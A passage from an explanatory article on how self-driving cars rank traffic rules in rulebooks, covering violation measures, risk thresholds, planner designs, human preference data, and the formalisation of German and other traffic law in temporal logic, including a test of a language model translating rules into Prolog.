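In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the highest-ranked rule on which the two trajectories differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines the alphabetical order of two words.

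In the rulebook framework of Censi and colleagues, no problem is infeasible. Even when every option breaks a rule, a car can use the rulebook to compare the options and find the least bad one.

Under a partial order, sometimes neither of two trajectories is better. In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches an obstacle and can stop behind it, pass close to it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest, so stopping is the worst option. Path length ranks lowest, and lane keeping and clearance are in between and are not ranked against each other. Passing within the lane is better for lane keeping but leaves less clearance than crossing, so the rulebook does not rank either option above the other. Censi and colleagues want to leave such choices open because they believe a good specification lets developers decide whatever its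 writers do not care about.

### What happens after the car breaks a rule?

The simplest measure of violation for a speed limit of 45 km/h is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. If the car has to exceed the limit to avoid a collision, its violation is 1 whether it drives at 46 km/h for a second or at 90 km/h for a minute, so the rule no longer gives it any reason to slow down.

A rule that the car may have to break therefore needs a measure that distinguishes small violations from large ones. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. The two measures can disagree:

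| Trajectory | Above the limit at all | Seconds above | Seconds × largest excess in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s above, up to 50 km/h | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 s above, up to 65 km/h | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Counting seconds favours the short burst at 65 km/h, while multiplying those seconds by the excess speed favours the longer stretch at 50 km/h. The designer has to decide which violation is worse, because both measures belong to the same rule and the ranking only compares different rules.

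For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the severity of the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking as hard as possible therefore still reduces the violation when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

### Adding detail without reversing earlier decisions

Traffic rules differ between countries but have much in common, so nuTonomy wanted to start from a shared rulebook and adapt it. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for this.

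| Operation | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Ranks two rules that had no ranking between them |
| Aggregation | Merges rules of equal rank into one |
| Augmentation | Adds a new rule below all the others |

They prove that if the original rulebook makes x strictly better than y, x is still strictly better after any number of these operations. The operations can therefore only settle comparisons that the original rulebook left open.

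Priority refinement can settle, for example, whether lane keeping or clearance ranks higher when a car passes an obstacle. Censi and colleagues planned paths past a stationary vehicle under both rankings. The car stayed in its lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, which brings weights back, but only between those rules. Before two such rules are merged, one trajectory beats another on them only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The designer can replace the two rules with a sum such as a·r₁ + b·r₂, where a and b are positive. The ratio of a to b then decides the cases where each trajectory is better on one rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes an ordinary weighted objective as a rulebook in which all the rules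 have equal rank. In one of nuTonomy's tests, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and its path depended on the weight inside a merged rule.

A new rule has to go at the bottom of the ranking because anywhere else it could overturn existing preferences. This limits the proof's practical use, since a missing safety rule probably belongs near the top, and engineers who add one there have to check again which preferences have changed.

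NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. They argue that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. Manufacturers would use the three operations to fill in the rest.

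### Should a car prefer a crash that is not its fault?

One priority Censi and colleagues discuss is whether a collision the car causes should count as worse than one somebody else causes. They tested this by giving a planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision.

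The car faced a vehicle driving the wrong way in the car's lane. Under a single rule for all collisions, which scored each collision by the car's expected speed at impact, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would not. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. According to Censi and colleagues, this ranking captures the idea behind Mobileye's RSS model.

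The obvious objection is that, under a strict ranking, the car accepts a harder crash to avoid blame, no matter how much harder. It would stay in its lane and crash at 15 m/s even if swerving would lead to only a bump at 1 m/s. Fault matters to courts and insurers, but the people in both vehicles have more reason to care about the speed of the crash.

The ranking has some merit. The vehicle in the opposite lane was where it should be, and swerving would move the harm from the driver who created the danger to one who did not. A car that stays in its lane is also easier for others to predict.

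The designer could instead put harm to people above fault. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example ranking for an urban taxi. But if the measure of harm is kinetic energy, two different crashes will almost never involve exactly the same amount, so the fault rule will almost never affect the choice. Fault either overrides any difference in severity or has practically no effect, unless the designer also decides how large a difference in severity must be to matter.

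### The stopped van under a ranking

If avoiding collisions ranks first, the same problem affects the car behind the stopped van. The rulebook needs violation measures for collision risk, the solid line and progress. For progress, the measure can be how far the car falls short of 60 metres.

| Measure | WAIT | SQUEEZE | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0 | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
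| Collision risk above 1 in 50,000 | 0 | 8 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Seconds over the line | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Metres short of 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

If raw collision risk ranks first, WAIT wins because it is the only option with no risk. The order of the line and progress rules makes no difference. Driving nearly always carries more risk than standing still, so under this ranking the car would hardly ever move, and the other rules would rarely affect its choice.

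The remedy is a threshold. If only risk above 1 in 50,000 counts as a violation, WAIT and CROSS tie at 0 and SQUEEZE is out. The next rule down then decides:

| Ranking, highest first | Best option |
|---|---|
| Raw risk, then line and progress in either order | WAIT |
| Risk above 1 in 50,000, line, progress | WAIT |
| Risk above 1 in 50,000, progress, line | CROSS |

If the designer leaves the line and progress unranked, the rulebook excludes SQUEEZE and leaves the choice between WAIT and CROSS to someone else.

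The threshold matters as much as the order. At a threshold of 1 in 5,000, all three options tie on risk, and SQUEEZE wins under both rankings because it stays inside the line and gets furthest.

A ranking also works better than hard limits when a fast car is approaching from behind. If waiting carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, CROSS is the only option below the threshold of 1 in 50,000, so the car chooses it no matter where the rule about the line ranks. With hard limits and slack variables, the car chose CROSS only when the penalty on excess risk was above about 50 million.

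A strict ranking never trades one rule off against another, which is convenient for the designer but leads to extreme behaviour. If staying behind the centre line ranks above making progress, the car will never cross the line to pass even an abandoned van. If the order is reversed, the car would drive on the wrong side for 40 seconds to gain a single metre.

Censi and colleagues avoid this problem in their obstacle example by splitting the progress rule in two. The rule against being blocked ranks above lane keeping, and the rule on path length ranks below it. For the van, the order from highest to lowest priority would be excess risk, blockage, crossing the line, and progress. The car would then cross the line to get past the van but not to gain a few metres in moving traffic. Someone still has to define when a road is blocked, because a van that has stopped for ten seconds looks much like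 one that will be there all day.

### Choosing the threshold

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a threshold in this way. While the car is planning, it does not know what other people will do, so each trajectory has a range of possible violations. The designer chooses a risk measure ρ, such as the average violation or the worst case, and a threshold γ. The violation that counts for trajectory τ is

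max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

All trajectories below the threshold are equally acceptable under the rule, which gives lower-ranked rules a chance to matter.

In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is approaching a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes it more likely that one of them will step into the road, because they may think the car is giving way.

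| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Squared speed at impact, if so | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 (no collision) | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 (no collision) | Lane keeping |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, with no ranking between those last two. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000, the best option is to keep the same speed. With a stricter limit, the car brakes to a stop, or moves over if the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of a metre. If the designer instead considers the worst case and accepts a squared impact speed of, say, 200, the car slows down gently.

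The probabilities are illustrative, but each of the four options is chosen under some setting of the risk measures and thresholds, while the ranking stays the same. A regulator therefore needs those measures and thresholds, as well as the published priority order, to predict how a car will drive. They are at least easier to discuss than weights, because people can understand them without knowing the formula. Most people would reject "a collision probability of at most 1 in 1,000" as far too high for passing a group of pedestrians.

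### How planners use a ranking

Planners used ranked rules before rulebooks existed. In minimum-violation planning, researchers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time, and typically measure a violation by how long it lasts. The planner looks for the trajectory that violates the top rule least, and uses lower rules to break ties. NuTonomy's cars used a version of this method. Developers first extended the partial order into a complete ranking, and the planner then searched a graph of possible movements for the best trajectory. Work on such planners continues, for instance in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

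#### Relaxing the lowest rules first

The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, then the next group alone, then both together, and so on. It uses penalties to limit how far the relaxed rules are violated. With N groups this can take up to 2^N attempts, though the planner stops at the first that succeeds.

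The researchers, from Boston University and the self-driving company Motional, tried this on three simulated scenes with eight rules. One scene closely resembles the case of the stopped van. A parked vehicle was in the way, a pedestrian had just got out of it, and another vehicle was driving nearby. No trajectory satisfied all the rules, so the planner relaxed the lowest-ranked one, which set a minimum speed. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there, which was correct under the ranking.

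Xiao and colleagues said this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort. The car then drove round the parked vehicle, partly outside its lane. This trajectory was worse under their own ranking, because it broke a more important rule than minimum speed. They overrode the ranking with their own judgment, which suggests that the ranking was missing something like the blockage rule.

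Xiao and colleagues also used the ranking to pass or fail hand-drawn trajectories. A trajectory fails if the planner can find a better one, and all three failed. In one scene, the drawn trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the planner found one that scored 0.54. The test would also fail a trajectory that was only slightly worse than the best. They acknowledge that the test could fail too many trajectories, and suggest adding a provisional pass.

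#### Turning a ranking into a reward

Trying many combinations of rules takes time. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid it by converting the ranking into a single reward. For N rules, with rule 1 the most important, the reward is the sum over all the rules of

a^(N − i + 1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ / N, with a > 2

Here ρᵢ measures how well the trajectory complies with rule i. It is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule, and always lies between −a/2 and a/2. The step function is 0 if ρᵢ is negative and 1 otherwise, so the trajectory either passes or fails each rule.

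The researchers set a to 2.01, which makes passing a rule always worth more than passing all the rules below it combined. With three rules, passing the top one is worth 8.12 points, the middle one 4.04 and the bottom one 2.01. A trajectory that passes only the top rule gets 8.12 points, and one that passes only the other two gets 6.05. The second part of the formula, which averages the ρ values, can change this 2.07-point gap by at most 2.01, so the first trajectory always scores higher.

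This is still a weighted sum, but it adds up passes and failures instead of metres and seconds, so no term can grow until it outweighs a more important one. But the weights have to grow exponentially with the number of rules. With nuTonomy's 15 rules, the top weight would be about 35,000. With 200 rules, it would have 61 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the lowest-ranked rules would be lost to rounding. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups and treating each group as one rule would bring the top weight down to about 4,300.

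When rules are counted only as passed or failed, a car that is over a line for half a second loses the same large number of points as one that is over it for ten seconds. Only the small averaging term distinguishes them. Censi and colleagues pointed out the same drawback for speed limits.

The planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories and then improves the best one in small steps. The second stage replaces the step function with a smooth curve so that the optimiser can calculate how small changes affect the reward. The planner may therefore miss the best trajectory overall. Veer and colleagues also assumed that the planner is given the other vehicles' future movements.

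They tested the planner in six simulated scenarios. Four took place on a road, with the rules ranked in this order: no collision, no crossing a solid line, no crossing a dashed line, pointing along the lane, driving at 2 m/s or more, and driving at 15 m/s or less. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner's car stopped if it was slow enough to do so. If it was too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line into a gap in the next lane, or crossed the solid line onto the shoulder when there was no gap. When the stationary car blocked only part of the lane, the planner's car drove past without leaving the lane. In the other two scenarios, the car was at a stop sign and either waited for crossing traffic or went first, depending on how far away that traffic was.

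The planner used the same settings in all six scenarios and took about 0.1 seconds per plan, and at most 0.13. The scenarios are enough to show that the conversion works as intended, but too few to show how often it would fail in ordinary traffic. The car that stopped behind the stationary one is also in the same position as WAIT. Both line rules rank above the minimum speed, so stopping ranks better than crossing a line as long as the car can stay where it is.

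#### Giving up strict priority for speed

Another way to keep the ranking strict is to optimise the top rule, then optimise each lower rule without worsening the results for the rules above it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) rejects this method because it requires solving several difficult problems for every plan. The researchers work at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving truck subsidiary. Their planner sorts the rules into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and solves a single problem that includes a slack penalty for each tier.

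The penalties differ by orders of magnitude, which makes the planner break lower-tier rules first, but a large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a small safety violation. Each penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so a very small violation is barely penalized. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their weights only favour the higher tiers and do not enforce a strict ranking.

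The planner typically took 28 milliseconds per plan and never more than 104. On 150 recorded scenarios from Waymo's data, it complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules about as well as the human drivers had, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But its compliance was 2 to 3 points lower than theirs on speed limits, staying on the drivable surface and keeping off surfaces that a car cannot cross. The planner records how far the car broke each rule, so engineers can see afterwards which rules it relaxed.

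### Do people rank trajectories the same way?

A planner can follow a ranking perfectly and still drive in a way people dislike. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) presents data that can test this. The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, and annotators chose which of two trajectories they preferred. Helou and colleagues used these choices to compare a rulebook, which they had written without looking at the data, with several machine-learning models simple enough to interpret.

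Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same data to check a newer rulebook. They collected 19 rules from earlier work. These could be ordered in more than 10^35 ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and used five of the groups in the test. Rules that directly affect people's safety came first, followed by keeping to the road layout, leaving enough room, being predictable to others, and taking precautions against later risks.

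Annotators often disagreed about which of two trajectories was better. In one case, they split eight to two. Chang and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the group's overall preference, and counted how often the rulebook matched it.

| Method | Agreement with the group |
|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 80.9% |
| The same ranking with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Learned models from Helou and colleagues | 79.1% and 82.3% |
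| A separate ranking for each scenario | 85.1% to 86.0% |
| A typical annotator | About 84% |

The fixed ranking did about as well as models trained on the data, though nobody had fitted it to these preferences. It also agreed with the group almost as often as a typical annotator did. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. But a method that predicts the majority can agree with it more often than any individual does, so it could exceed 84 per cent.

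The results for separate rankings need more caution, because the algorithm chose the best order for each scenario using the annotators' preferences, and the score seems to come from those same preferences. The score therefore shows the most that reordering could help, not how well a car would choose a ranking in a new situation. With the safety group fixed at the top, there are 24 ways to order the other four. Trying them all reproduced no more than 86.0 per cent of the preferences, so the other 14 per cent don't fit any order of these groups with these measures.

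In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the fixed ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the situation. Ranking predictability above clearance resolved this scenario, but Chang and colleagues suggest that a better rule would distinguish between situations the car creates and those that others create. Annotators therefore seem to care about responsibility, at least when nobody gets hurt. This gives some support to the intuition behind nuTonomy's fault rule, but not to accepting a harder crash.

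#### The same ranking with a different definition

Chang and colleagues also changed how they defined individual rules while keeping the ranking fixed. Their original rule for staying on the correct side of the road applied to the whole car. When they applied it only to the car's centre point, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent.

In the van example, such a change can reverse the decision even if the order of the rules stays the same. When the line rule ranks above progress, WAIT wins under the original definition. But CROSS takes the car only partly over the line. If the car's centre point stays on the correct side, the new definition gives CROSS a violation of 0, and CROSS wins because it makes more progress.

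Another change was to use the direction the car was pointing, instead of its future path, to decide whether another vehicle was in front or to one side. This changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule settled the comparison in 251 cases. Engineers can name the rule behind a decision, which is one attraction of a ranking. In those cases, though, which rule they name depends on a technical detail that few people outside the team would notice.

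#### Progress and comfort

The test left out the groups for progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset. Chang and colleagues say that including them would not have lowered the agreement, since they rank lowest. Rules at the bottom can only break ties, but the test provides no evidence that progress and comfort belong there. Whether a car should cross a line to get past a stopped van depends on where these groups rank.

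One position in the ranking may not suit every situation. The DriveCritic annotator's choices, for example, did not fit any fixed trade-off between lane keeping and progress. Chang and colleagues themselves would move progress above the road-layout rules for an ambulance on duty, which may have to drive against traffic. They add that in Tesla's puddle example, the car put its passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

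## How is traffic law turned into rules a car can be scored on?

Many rulebook rules come from traffic law, which was written for people. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front and, after overtaking, to move back to the right "as soon as possible". A driver can act on those words and a court can interpret them afterwards, but a computer needs a formula that gives a definite answer at every moment of a drive.

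In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) divide the work of formalising traffic law into two tasks. Codification turns the structure of a legal sentence into logic. Concretisation defines each term in the sentence, such as "safe distance", using positions, speeds and accelerations. They find concretisation harder. Several of them belonged to Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which has been formalising German and international traffic rules since 2015.

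### A stop sign, step by step

At a German stop sign, a driver must stop and give way. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) first restate the duty to stop more precisely, as a requirement that the car stand still in front of the stop line for a set time before entering the junction. They then break this requirement into predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment.

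| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Stop line in front | The line is ahead of the car and less than 1 m away |
| Standstill | The car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s |
| Passing the stop line | The line is in front now but not at the next time step |
| Working traffic light | The junction ahead has a light that is switched on |

The rule also depends on the order of events, because the car has to stop before it crosses the line. Temporal logic expresses this order with operators that refer to other moments.

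| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Always | True now and at every later moment |
| Eventually | True now or at some later moment |
| A until B | A stays true until B becomes true |
| Once | True now or at some earlier moment |
| A since B | A has stayed true since B was last true |

A time limit can follow an operator, so "eventually within 1 s" covers only the next second. The stop-sign rule then reads

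always [(passing the stop line and stop sign and no working traffic light) ⇒ once (for 3 s: stop line in front and standstill)]

The arrow means "requires", so whenever the car passes the line, it must already have stood still within a metre of it for three seconds. The researchers chose the metre and the three seconds, neither of which is in the legal text for the sign.

The condition about traffic lights is an exception, because a working light replaces the sign. If the light is switched off, the exception no longer applies and the car has to stop at the sign.

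A separate rule on giving way forbids the car to enter the junction if it would endanger a vehicle with priority. The car counts as endangering the other vehicle if it makes that vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres, if it is in the other's path less than a second before the other arrives, or if it enters within half a second after the other has left.

A precise formula can still fail to capture the law. The group's rule for yellow lights forbids a car to drive through if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². As printed, the formula applies only if stopping has been possible at every moment since the light turned yellow, including the present one. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop at that rate, so it can stop easily if the light turns yellow when it is 25 metres away. But if it keeps going, it is soon too close to stop, and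 the formula no longer forbids it to drive through. Checking only whether the car could stop when the light turned yellow would close this loophole.

### Robustness: how badly did the car break the rule?

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance, gives each formula a true-or-false answer and a number called its robustness. Robustness is positive if the trajectory complies with the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. A rulebook can use the absolute value of a negative robustness as a violation measure.

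Each predicate gets a margin, such as the actual gap minus the required gap. The operators then combine the margins:

- "and" and "always" take the smallest value
- "or" and "eventually" take the largest
- "not" reverses the sign

The duty to keep a safe distance makes a good example. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, calculate the required distance on German motorways as

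d = v² / (2 · 10) − v_f² / (2 · 10.5) + 0.3v

where v is the car's own speed and v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front, both in m/s. It has the same form as the RSS formula, but with no acceleration during the response time of 0.3 seconds, and with braking at 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle in front.

Suppose the vehicle in front keeps to 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car comes up behind it a little faster, then slows down.

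| Time | Own speed | Gap | Required gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 31 m/s | 15.0 m | 14.5 m | +0.5 m |
| 1 s | 31 m/s | 14.0 m | 14.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 13.5 m | 11.1 m | +2.4 m |
| 3 s | 29 m/s | 14.0 m | 7.9 m | +6.1 m |

The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the smallest margin, −0.5 metres, so the car broke the rule by half a metre. This happened one second into the drive. The gap was smallest a second later, but by then the car had slowed down and needed less room.

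The full rule has an exception for vehicles that cut in. If the vehicle in front had started cutting in at 0 seconds, the car would have had three seconds to restore the distance, and this trajectory would comply.

At 15 m/s, this formula requires a gap of 5.0 metres. The RSS example for the same speed required 25.7 metres, mainly because it assumed the rear car might brake at only 4 m/s². Both are reasonable readings of a duty to be able to stop if the vehicle ahead "suddenly slows down or stops".

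Robustness also has the same problem with units as weighted sums. The stop-sign rule uses "and" to combine a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, and takes the smaller margin regardless of units. Suppose one car stops for three seconds 1.2 metres before the line, which is 0.2 metres too early. Another creeps up to the line at 0.3 m/s without stopping, which is 0.2 m/s too fast. Both get a robustness of −0.2, though most people would say that only the second car ignored the sign. Rescaling the margins would give the cars different scores, but somebody would have to choose the scale.

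Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, put all predicates on one scale by measuring how likely each is to stay true or false. Take the predicate "in the same lane as the vehicle ahead". Their method generates many trajectories that the car could follow over the next few moments and calculates P, the average share in which the predicate keeps its present value. If the predicate is true now, its robustness is

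(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest shares for that predicate when it is true. If P is 0.9 and the range is 0.5 to 1, the robustness is 0.8. A predicate that is false now gets a negative value in the same way. Two cars at the same distance from a lane marking can therefore score differently if one is driving parallel to it and the other is drifting across. Generating trajectories is slow, so the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate the result. A planner that used these values obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers in their dataset.

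Robustness, the standard measure, sometimes stops distinguishing between violations. If it measures how much of the car is off the drivable area, it stays the same once the whole car is off, however far the car goes. Chang and colleagues therefore added the car's squared distance from the drivable area to the measure in ScenicRules.

### How often do people break the formal rules?

Researchers can check a formal rule against recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their motorway rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds.

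| Motorway rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without a reason | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds, even though the distance rule was lenient. It assumed a response time of only 0.3 seconds, which requires a gap of 11 metres between two cars travelling at 30 m/s. A response time of one second would require 32 metres.

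The figures also depend on how researchers count. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) measured the share of time instead of the share of vehicles, on merging roads in Germany and China. Assuming a response time of one second, drivers were too close to the vehicle in front for about 8 per cent of the time in the German data and 4 per cent in the Chinese data. In both countries, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

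At two German junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of these vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. If 80 in every 100 had no stop sign, for example, the 10 violations would all come from the other 20, a violation rate of half. Maierhofer and colleagues report that drivers typically rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

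The same paper reports that 18 per cent of simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, most of them only by stopping slightly too late.

Results like these can reveal mistakes in the formulas. Esterle and colleagues used recorded driving to correct their predicates, and they suggest that a violation rate close to 100 per cent would probably mean the formula was wrong. A rate of 37 per cent is harder to interpret, because the drivers may have been following too closely or the formula may be stricter than a court would be. The designer cannot tell which from recordings, but needs to know before using the formula as a hard constraint.

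### What resists formalisation?

#### Vague words

Courts have clarified some vague terms. German law requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the vehicle being overtaken, and a court has set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars too.

Other terms have no official number. German drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but Esterle and colleagues found no traffic density that an automated car could use as a threshold, so they defined dense traffic as eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres.

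Two teams can also read the same phrase differently. Rizaldi and colleagues formalise the duty to return to the right "as soon as possible" as

always (merging back ⇔ safe to return)

The double arrow means the two must be true at the same moment, so a car that stays in the left lane after it could safely return breaks the rule. Esterle and colleagues require only that the car not return before it is safe, because the law allows drivers to stay left in several situations. Under their version, a car can stay in the left lane indefinitely without breaking this rule.

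#### Exceptions, and exceptions to them

Esterle and colleagues write each rule as "always (premise ⇒ conclusion)" and add the opposite of every exception to the premise. For the ban on passing on the right, the premise is

not in a diverging lane, and not in an acceleration lane, and not in dense traffic, and (not in a built-up area, or on a motorway)

The last part contains an exception to an exception, because drivers may pass on the right in towns but not on a motorway that runs through one. Without the brackets, "or on a motorway" would cancel every other exception for motorway traffic.

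The conclusion uses "until" to describe a forbidden sequence, in which the car is behind another vehicle until it is to that vehicle's right, and then stays to the right until it is in front.

This method works as long as the designer can list all the exceptions, but some exceptions apply to the whole traffic code. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, exempts priority vehicles from the other rules but still requires them to avoid causing damage. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) treats this exemption as a metarule, a rule that changes the meaning of other rules.

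Under German law, a police officer's signals take precedence over lights, signs and all other traffic rules, but drivers still have a duty of care. If an officer waves a car through a red light while someone is still on the crossing, the car has to wait. Maierhofer and colleagues leave officers' signals out of their junction rules, along with pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views.

#### Contradictions and local differences

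Traffic law is sometimes inconsistent. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let vehicles in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other because the regulation does not make the second an exception to the first. Courts have often divided the blame after a collision in such a merge, so their rulings do not settle which rule a planner should follow.

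The rule about merging one at a time is in German law but not in the Vienna Convention, and some US states have begun to adopt it. Rules for turning right at a red light also vary by place. German drivers may do so only after stopping and only where a green arrow sign allows it, whereas most of the United States allows it unless a sign forbids it. Predicates such as "at a red light" and "standstill" can therefore stay the same across borders, but engineers have to rewrite the formulas that use them.

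#### Prakken's analysis and defeasible logic

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), a case study of Dutch law, the legal scholar and computer scientist Henry Prakken examined obstacles that researchers in AI and law had long known: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common sense. He also asked how far those researchers' models of legal reasoning could help.

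One such model is defeasible logic, in which a rule gives a conclusion that a stronger rule can overturn. For the officer at the red light, it needs three rules:

1. If the light is red, the car must stop.
2. If an officer waves the car on, it must go.
3. If someone is in the way, the car must stop.

The designer then states that rule 2 defeats rule 1 and that rule 3 defeats rule 2. To add another exception, the designer writes a new rule and states which rules it defeats. The old rules stay as they are, whereas in the premise-and-conclusion method the designer has to edit an existing formula for every new exception.

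*Traffic Rules Encoding Using Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to driving. Deontic logic adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions, so the formal rule can keep the difference between "must" and "may".

Defeasible logic and rulebooks both rank rules, but they treat an overridden rule differently. Suppose a car goes through a red light because a police officer directs it to. Under a rulebook, the car violates the red-light rule to satisfy a more important one. In defeasible logic, the red-light rule does not apply in this case, so the car has violated nothing. This is closer to how a lawyer would describe the event, and it changes the total if someone later counts the car's violations.

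Rizaldi and Althoff wanted specifications they could test a car against. They decided against deontic logic because they considered it better suited to proving that one legal statement follows from others. Neither deontic logic nor the approach they chose helps the car recognise that a person waving is a police officer, or decide what distance is "sufficient".

### Can language models do the translating?

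Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time. Language models are now the most common tool for translating ordinary language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), though most of that work is not about traffic law.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. German courts had derived all 20 from a single road marking, the solid white line. The researchers gave the model a list of 60 existing predicates and tried three methods.

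| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Simplified, more logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary English in four guided stages, without examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions. It then describes the road scene in words, writes the logic, and presents the result with an explanation. Describing the scene makes unstated assumptions in the law explicit, such as that a road with a solid centre line has oncoming traffic.

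The four-stage method's lead depends on three of the 20 rules, so a different set of rules could change the result. The method failed on two rules that at least one of the other methods translated correctly, and all three methods failed on another three.

The errors were often small changes in wording with large effects. One rule covers lanes marked for going straight or turning left. When given the rule in ordinary English, with examples, the model produced "and" instead of "or", so the rule would have applied only to lanes marked for both. Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking in a lane too narrow to overtake in without crossing the line. None of the methods captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban.

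Zin and colleagues describe three broader weaknesses:

- The model turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.
- It often translated exceptions correctly but did not consistently state which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.
- It translated "safe distance" into a predicate called safe_distance, without any number.

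Newer models than GPT-4.1 may avoid the first two. The third is not really a translation error, because the law contains no number to translate. One of the 20 rules lets a driver cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases", and even a faithful translation leaves open whether a stopped van counts as one.

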